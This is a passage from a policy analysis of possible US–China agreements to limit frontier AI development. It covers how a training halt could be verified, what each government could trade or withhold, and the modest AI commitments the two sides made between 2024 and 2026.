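If every new chip goes to a monitored site, governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Under Plan A, companies could sell chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would work in the factories and confirm where each chip went. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking chips through production, testing, packaging and installation.

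This is the most practical of the checks because of the supply chain, and it needs little new technology. Almost all frontier chips depend on the TSMC plants, the three memory makers, and an advanced packaging process that TSMC also dominates. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, which would be drastic but easy to confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too big and complicated. That could change if smaller amounts of compute became dangerous, though they expect hidden data centres to become a problem sooner.

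They leave aside legal and sovereignty questions, which is where the weakness lies. Chinese auditors would need access to plants in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. American auditors would need access to SMIC, whose production the United States has spent years trying to hold back. Each group would learn a good deal about how the other country's suppliers work.

### Confirming what the chips are doing

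Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from banned training. Both designs allow inference, which means running a finished model for customers. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access and later replace some of the visits with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

Inspectors could also audit how a site uses its chips. The operator would record every job and inspectors would check a sample, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a banned run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A low training threshold makes the biggest data centres the hardest to audit. At the draft's rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would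 have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out such a run. At a site as large as Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, they would have to account for 99.97%.

Inspectors can check the records by repeating some of the declared jobs and seeing whether the results match, but they need a computer that both governments trust, which is difficult to find. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network, so that each government can repeat the work on machines it trusts. The two would then compare results under controlled and confidential conditions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to collect the evidence where a cluster connects to the outside world, so that inspectors need not examine each chip.

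A simpler method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because training across many chips needs far more communication than answering questions in text. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors any code. But 128 H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ limit on their own in about three months. The same chips would need about 125 years to reach Grok 4's scale, so the method suits a high threshold much better than a low one.

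Most of these tools are not finished. Plan A allows one to two years to prepare its monitoring devices. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Cankaya's paper is a working draft that asks specialists to find its mistakes. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two companies already working on such tools. Lucid Computing's software reports whether a chip is training a model, and Amodo Design repeats parts of a workload. Both methods need the cooperation of the party being inspected, and neither can find a hidden data centre.

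If inspectors remain unsure, they can have the operator switch the chips off and then confirm that they stay off. This works today, but it also stops permitted uses of AI.

### Checking that banned research has stopped

Chip controls are less effective at restricting research, because developing a good idea may take very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

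Tracking chips would still provide some evidence of secret work. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project trying to advance the frontier would eventually need bigger tests, which would be easier to detect.

Inspectors would otherwise have to rely on people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough that governments could keep track of the most important ones. He lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowing, interviews, search warrants, auditors stationed inside companies, and AI tools that screen research code for banned work. Whistleblowers could be paid, as they are by the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families,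 which would matter a great deal to a Chinese engineer who reported a state project.

Some of these methods have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets members demand inspections anywhere at short notice, although none ever has. Other methods are less proven. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors work as a screening tool, and automated code review would need a way to prove that the right code went through review every time.

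Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to 1% to 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If the field consisted only of the 5,000 or so researchers at the leading companies, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people, enough to staff a serious lab. AI systems could also take over more of the work. They are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, although people would object less to monitoring them closely.

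Neither country has much experience with outside inspection of AI labs. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a permanent place inside a lab. In the United States, giving evaluators such a place is still only a proposal. Verification is weakest for research, so a treaty that depended on a research ban would rely more on informants and intelligence work than on monitoring devices.

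### Why openness is hard to offer

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons even when both sides would save money by doing so. Each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. A state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections, but these also reveal other things to its rival, such as where a base is vulnerable. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating without giving the rival a dangerous advantage, and sometimes that is impossible.

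In their model one state may arm in secret while the other watches. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state notices it with probability τ. S is the total value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is what successful arming is worth to the cheat compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. A deal can hold without inspections if

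δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the value the cheat could forfeit, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 10 and *k* is 0.1. Then τ must be at least 39%. If satellites and spies can achieve a τ of only 20%, the deal needs inspections, and the information from them may increase the inspecting state's temptation to attack or break the deal. If S is 4 and nothing else changes, a τ of 14% is enough. Two governments that saw a race as very harmful could therefore accept less intrusive checks.

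Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced the world that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might show its military weakness, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor alone, and accepted inspections in the rare cases where they revealed little beyond compliance.

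*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control agreements are easier to reach when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't widely used in ordinary industry. Missile silos meet both conditions, while biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon, meets neither. AI falls somewhere in between, because a large data centre is easy to see but may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, lists what an inspector might learn there, including how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading lab organises its training.

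Counting chips probably places little burden on the inspected country, but checking workloads could place a heavy one on it, in ways that Gan's price for monitoring does not include.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. A company could use them to prove that no training run had passed the threshold while keeping its methods secret.

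Those proofs depend on the hardware that produces them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a determined government. China also has reason to distrust devices built into the American-designed chips it relies on. Free Times reports that Chinese scepticism grew after American lawmakers suggested in 2025 that AI chips be tracked and remotely disabled. Cankaya's scheme deals with this better than a secure chip would, because each government repeats the work on its own machines. But someone still has to install the devices that copy the traffic, and both governments have to agree that those devices work as claimed.

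Narrow reports can also reveal more than they seem to. *Proving the Negative* warns that a series of bare totals might show how often a lab runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity data and hiring records, the totals could show much more, and better AI will later extract more from stored data. The article calls for systems that let the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It is still unclear whether such a system would hold up against a determined government.

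Running commercial AI at dedicated sites, as Plan A intends, would also help, because inspectors could visit them without seeing military work. The armed forces would then have to give up frontier AI or run it somewhere inspectors cannot go, and neither government has shown any interest in giving it up.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, doubts in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing would offer the necessary openness. He notes that China hesitates to accept transparency even in traditional arms control and appears to be racing towards nuclear parity before it negotiates. But in a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that rivals expecting deception have sometimes accepted intrusive checks during periods of domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader.

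Negotiators may also settle for a narrower agreement. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. A complete ban needed inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. In an AI agreement, the research ban would be the obvious part to leave out.

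### What could start now

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, has twelve authors from both sides. It draws lessons from past cooperation, then examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. A claim such as "no training run at this site passed 10²⁴ FLOP in June" is at least testable, whereas "China is not building dangerous AI" is too broad to verify.

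Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to match the tools above fairly well, with inspectors and auditors in the first group, cryptographic proofs in the second, and devices built into chips or data centres in the third. They treat the three approaches as complementary and do not favour one. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, more testing, and talks with officials and companies. They do not claim that a halt could be verified today.

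Others are more optimistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Two governments in a hurry could therefore start with inspectors and cameras, though they would reveal more to each other than if they waited a couple of years for less intrusive devices.

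Work on those devices can start before any treaty is signed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed it up so that an agreement would be possible if one became necessary. Shih and colleagues want research that both countries trust, which is harder to arrange than research funded by one country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, think verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, since rivals can work on it without helping each other build more dangerous AI.

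## What each side would want in return

Good verification would let each government check whether the other was keeping an agreement, but it would not give either a reason to sign one. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and American developers have far more compute. Any restriction would affect the American lead, and the two main designs would affect it in opposite ways.

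### A freeze or a shared ceiling

Under a freeze, both countries stop where they are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close to a freeze. It bans large new training runs but lets people keep using existing models, so American companies would still have the better models, perhaps for decades.

Under a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, the leader reaches the ceiling first and must then wait while the follower keeps improving. Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap once the leader stops, so the two countries would have equally capable models for about four of those five years. The United States might still have more compute when development restarted, but it would have lost its lead in models.

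China therefore has a reason to refuse a freeze, and the United States has a reason to refuse a ceiling. Gan's game allows a rough estimate of how much inequality an agreement could survive. Keep its values of 1 for survival and another 4 for full control, and suppose a country expects half of the control in a race and a share *x* of it under an agreement. Before monitoring costs, the agreement is worth

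V = 0.9(1 + 4x) − 0.2

With a 12-month response window and *m* findings a month, the country joins and keeps its word only if

V − 27m ≥ 1.0 and V ≥ 3.2e^(−12m) + 1.0(1 − e^(−12m))

No value of *m* meets both conditions unless *x* is at least about 43%. A freeze that left China expecting 40% of control would therefore fail from the start, even though it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%. The minimum rises as the response window shrinks. It is 47% after a year and reaches 50% at month 18.9, when only an equal split would work. The exact percentages mean little, but by this logic an agreement could start with a modest American advantage but not keep it for long.

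### What Washington can withhold

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. President Trump loosened one restriction in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its newest, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included a cap on shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers and a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on the way.

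Few of these chips have reached China, although Chinese companies want them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large imports. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips and has not explained why.

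An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile equals more than a fifth of all the compute that ChinaTalk estimated China had in April. Beijing is giving up a great deal of compute during a shortage to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. An American offer of more chips is therefore worth less to the Chinese government than to Chinese companies, unless it comes with some assurance that the supply will last.

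Chinese companies had been getting around these limits by renting chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and a training run the size of Grok 4's would take some 21 years on that many. Chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that report on their chips. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

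This rule could quickly hurt Chinese AI companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, and the White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. But the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia could try to rent them in Virginia.

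The strongest measure Washington still has in reserve is tighter control of the machines that print circuits. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but it can buy older immersion lithography machines, which can also make AI chips, though less efficiently. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 of these a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. At that rate it could approach the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's own immersion machines are not ready for production, and that American and allied companies are speeding up their progress by servicing equipment in China. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the controls on immersion machines to the whole country, but Washington would need Dutch cooperation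 to make this work well.

### The charge of model copying

American companies and officials, for their part, accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of another, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a February disclosure of 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude, about 13 million of which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. It also said Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own, according to NDTV. Beijing calls the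 American claims groundless and accuses Washington of a double standard.

Anthropic has an interest in the charge because it wants tighter controls on China, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved. The Institute for Progress estimate of how many months China gains is the most careful so far, but its evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model, is too thin to support a treaty.

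American companies can reduce copying without any agreement. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But the code a model writes and the actions it takes remain visible, and a copier can check code automatically by running it. China could help by punishing the companies involved, and it may have its own reason to do so. NDTV reports that Chinese resellers pass customers' queries to Claude through foreign proxies, and Chinese regulators dislike data leaks. Beijing would therefore give up fairly little by promising to stop the copying. The promise would also matter less during a halt, when American companies would be producing little new to copy.

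### What Beijing can withhold

China's most effective tool has been its control of rare earths, metals needed to make precision-guided missiles, drones and other high-tech products. It imposed export controls on seven of them in April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, and widened the controls in October. The Trump administration retreated from its three-digit tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. That rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In return, China paused its newest controls, and it has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027.

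A second set of restrictions began as a direct response to chip controls. In December 2024 China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the ban is on hold until 27 January, and that China accounts for 99% of the world's primary gallium. It also reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures to the new rental rule, which the ministry said broke understandings between the two leaders. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says that Beijing has not dismantled anything. Its general licensing system and its ban on sales for American military use remain in force.

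China also makes many of the components in American data centres, as the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told NDTV. This leverage is harder to judge, because a cutoff would slow American construction but also deprive Chinese manufacturers of customers and push Washington to find other suppliers. The United States has already effectively banned Chinese power inverters on security grounds.

China's chip programme gives Beijing bargaining power more because of what it may become than because of what it produces now. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* expects Huawei to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by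 2028. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief does not find that date credible for the most advanced chips. But even slow progress weakens the American position a little each year, and Beijing would be reluctant to trade the programme away because it is China's way to escape American pressure.

The two countries' export controls also take effect at different speeds. A factory that runs out of rare earths has to stop, while chips that China already owns keep running after a ban on new ones. This favours China in a short confrontation, but over several years it probably favours the United States, which can develop other sources of minerals faster than China can replace ASML's chipmaking machines.

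### Threatening to throttle

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) for the legal site Lawfare, argues that China will not agree to a freeze that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States wants to avoid a deal that binds only itself, so the article recommends that Washington be ready to threaten throttling to push China towards a mutual one. Refusing would leave China facing that threat, which makes a deal that removes it more attractive.

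The calculation above supports the claim about second place and gives a rough idea of how much a threat of throttling could achieve. If throttling cut the share of control that China expected from a race from 50% to 40%, racing would be worth 0.76 to it instead of 1.0, and the smallest share it would accept under an agreement would fall from 43% to about 39%. That share would fall by only about four points because a successful secret advance would still be worth as much to China as before. Washington could use throttling to get China to negotiate and perhaps to keep a small edge, but not to make China content with a large and lasting disadvantage.

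Salib's approach also has to work even if China retaliates. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes China's response to the 2025 tariffs as "massive" and effective, and says that Trump backed down. Both governments would remember that in a second attempt. The ChinaTalk discussion of lithography suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction might be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. That is plausible, but a restriction mild enough to avoid retaliation may also be too mild to make Beijing negotiate.

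Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would lift the pressure if it signed. American policy on the H200 has changed twice in a year, and Congress is considering bills that would write chip restrictions into law. Such a law would make the pressure more durable but also harder for a president to trade away. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, and presents a middle path as more likely than either. A middle path would suit Salib's plan badly, because controls that are easy to evade put little pressure on Beijing, and relief from controls that change every few months is not much of a reward.

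### Building a longer lead first

Fist and colleagues recommend much the same tools for a different purpose. Their August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that a longer American lead would give Washington more time to manage the risks of automated AI research and a stronger position in negotiations. They estimate that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have access to only about 10 times as much, because China also obtains it through licensed sales, smuggling, overseas manufacturing and rented chips. Closing those channels and tightening controls on chipmaking machines could raise the advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add about seven more months. In the best case, IFP thinks, the lead could exceed two years. The report also calls for Washington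 to start discussing risk guidelines and verification with Beijing now.

A two-year lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, because without copying, China would need at least two years to catch up after an American halt, twice as long as in Gan's main example. That extra leverage can make China more eager for a deal. But a country that can safely slow down alone has less need of a partner, and a partner that is further behind has more to lose from a freeze.

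On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead before it slows down. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, getting ahead first can justify delay indefinitely. In a comment carried by Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House says that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The case made by Fist and colleagues is strongest if Washington decides in advance what it would accept in exchange for its lead, but their report does not specify this.

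### Whether Beijing thinks safety is a pretext

The opposite worry is that pressure has already discredited the argument for restraint. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished a September article from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in which two Chinese commentators argued that, in the American debate over slowing AI, officials who reject a slowdown and companies that call for one both want to preserve American dominance. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down and said that each wanted the others to.

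Comments in a state newspaper are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, but the American essay that prompted them gave the commentators ample material for criticism. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing frontier AI, but also for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* says that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. It also points out that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while America still led, and that China would be accepting a limit just as its own advantages, such as abundant electricity, were becoming clearer.

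The suspicion has some basis in history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned, around 2022, into a policy of slowing China. It notes that the idea of compute as a chokepoint first became popular among AI alignment researchers. A Chinese official who knew this could reasonably wonder whether inspectors and training thresholds were the next stage of the same policy. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could push China into one.

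Controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, however. China held talks on AI in September with the controls in place, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen days after the rental rule came out. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that China would like Washington to remove its "containment measures" if it wants cooperation, and that dialogue needs mutual political trust first. Since the talks went ahead anyway, that looks more like an opening demand than a fixed condition. Controls probably do the most damage when American speakers present them as part of the safety case, because that gives Chinese officials who would rather refuse a limit an easy reason to do so.

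### What a trade might contain

An exchange of chips for inspection seems the most promising, because each side would be giving something the other has trouble getting elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue that American rules should aim to keep total compute ahead instead of keeping each chip a generation behind. They were writing about export policy, but a negotiated total would also suit an agreement. China could buy American chips up to an agreed number if they went into declared data centres that inspectors could visit. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be a natural first batch, since both governments already know where they are. Other terms could go alongside:

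| Issue | The United States could offer | China could offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Lasting licences for chips in monitored sites | A full declaration, including smuggled and rented chips |
| **Chipmaking** | No further limits on immersion machines | A cap on its output of AI chips |
| **Copying** | No blacklisting of companies that stop | Penalties for companies that continue |
| **Minerals** | Lower tariffs | Long-term export licences |

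The truce of 2025 shows how such terms could work between governments that distrust each other. Each suspended some of its strongest measures until a fixed date instead of repealing them, and could bring them back if the other broke the deal. But those suspensions now run for only two months at a time, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. If limits on AI were part of the same package, a dispute over tariffs could end them. Negotiators would do better to put chips and inspections in a separate agreement with longer terms, and leave minerals and tariffs in the trade talks.

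More compute for China would also shorten the response window, which shrinks as the two countries' compute becomes more equal. But China's position has to improve over time for the agreement to stay worthwhile. China could gain equal standing in other ways. The council of two proposed by Scher and colleagues gives each government the same veto regardless of how many chips it has. Sharing the medical and economic benefits of existing AI would also improve China's position without helping anyone build a more advanced model.

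Washington could also offer assurances about how it would use its lead. Guest and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and they draw on research into how states make such promises credible. The United States would give up little material advantage by making this promise, but it would be hard to make convincing because the United States could break it once it was far enough ahead.

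A smaller exchange could come first. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments begin by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and sharing some AI research. Both steps are easy to accept because they don't change who is ahead, but they also don't limit AI development.

### Why position outweighs shared gain

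In most trade, a government can accept that its partner gains more, because its own country still ends up richer. Unequal gains are harder to accept when the partner could use its larger share to dictate terms later. Advanced AI might allow that, so a deal that made both countries safer could still look like a defeat to the one that ended up behind.

If Gan had valued full control at only 1, the same as survival, a successful secret advance would be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.8 = 0.8. An agreement that gave a country 11% of the control would be worth the same, so the country would have no reason to cheat, even without inspectors. The difficulty over who leads comes almost entirely from valuing control at four times survival. Nobody knows the true ratio for either government, and it could fall if their leaders came to believe that a race might kill them.

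Public statements suggest that each side would still want a lot in return for limits on AI. Sputnik reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the United States would lose its competitive edge. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. A negotiator who remembers that the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war but still collapsed will want to know where a limit on AI leaves China in ten years before asking how much danger it removes.

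## What the two governments have agreed, and the politics that limit it

Since 2024, American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI and made each other a few short promises. None limits how capable a model may become or how much compute anyone may use to train one. They are still the best evidence of what the two governments will accept today and how much of it they will put in writing.

### Two steps in 2024

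The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to a China Radio account carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Радио Китай: Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, officials discussed the risks of AI, its global governance and ways to support its development. China offered to work on global standards with other countries, including the United States, and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The account lists no commitments, and the two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

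In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. They set out no way to check compliance, but a nuclear launch is a single decision that very few people can make, so each side had a fairly clear idea of what the other had promised.

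### A restart in Beijing

Talks resumed because of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. By then AI had become a cybersecurity problem for both countries. Just before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that frontier models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. After the summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

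Taken literally, that would be a large concession by China. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so keeping capable models from non-state actors would mean ending those releases. Neither government has announced such a change.

Beijing described the outcome in broader terms. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue and that the two countries should promote "the development and governance of AI" together, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced a dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it informally.

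### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The AI dialogue began in September as part of the trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had set up the dialogue under the trade-consultation mechanism and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesman also called it the two countries' "first" dialogue on AI, a description that leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

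Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own text, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The AI agreement consists only of a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents. The Chinese text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

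The governments also differed over what to call the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that the two countries could seek consensus as the technology developed. The term could cause trouble in a treaty, because American government documents now use it for all AI, while the people who want to ban superintelligence mean a system far more capable than any human. A negotiator who agreed to "limits on SI" would need to know which meaning applied.

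### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent set out a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

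The main result on AI is known from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The official Chinese version is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua wrote that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems.

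Bessent's statements leave the scope of the agreement unclear. His first wording covers "any military decisions". He also said, according to The Straits Times, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is much narrower. Armies already use AI to recognise objects in drone images and to assess threats, which the first wording could cover but the second probably would not. Washington also has not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

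Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations. Liao also said that China's armed forces want AI precisely to make decisions faster than their enemies.

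The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but less clear and less official. Both presidents could easily agree to it, since neither is likely to want a machine starting a war without him. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of whether either would accept a limit that slowed his own country's companies.

### Whether the November round took place

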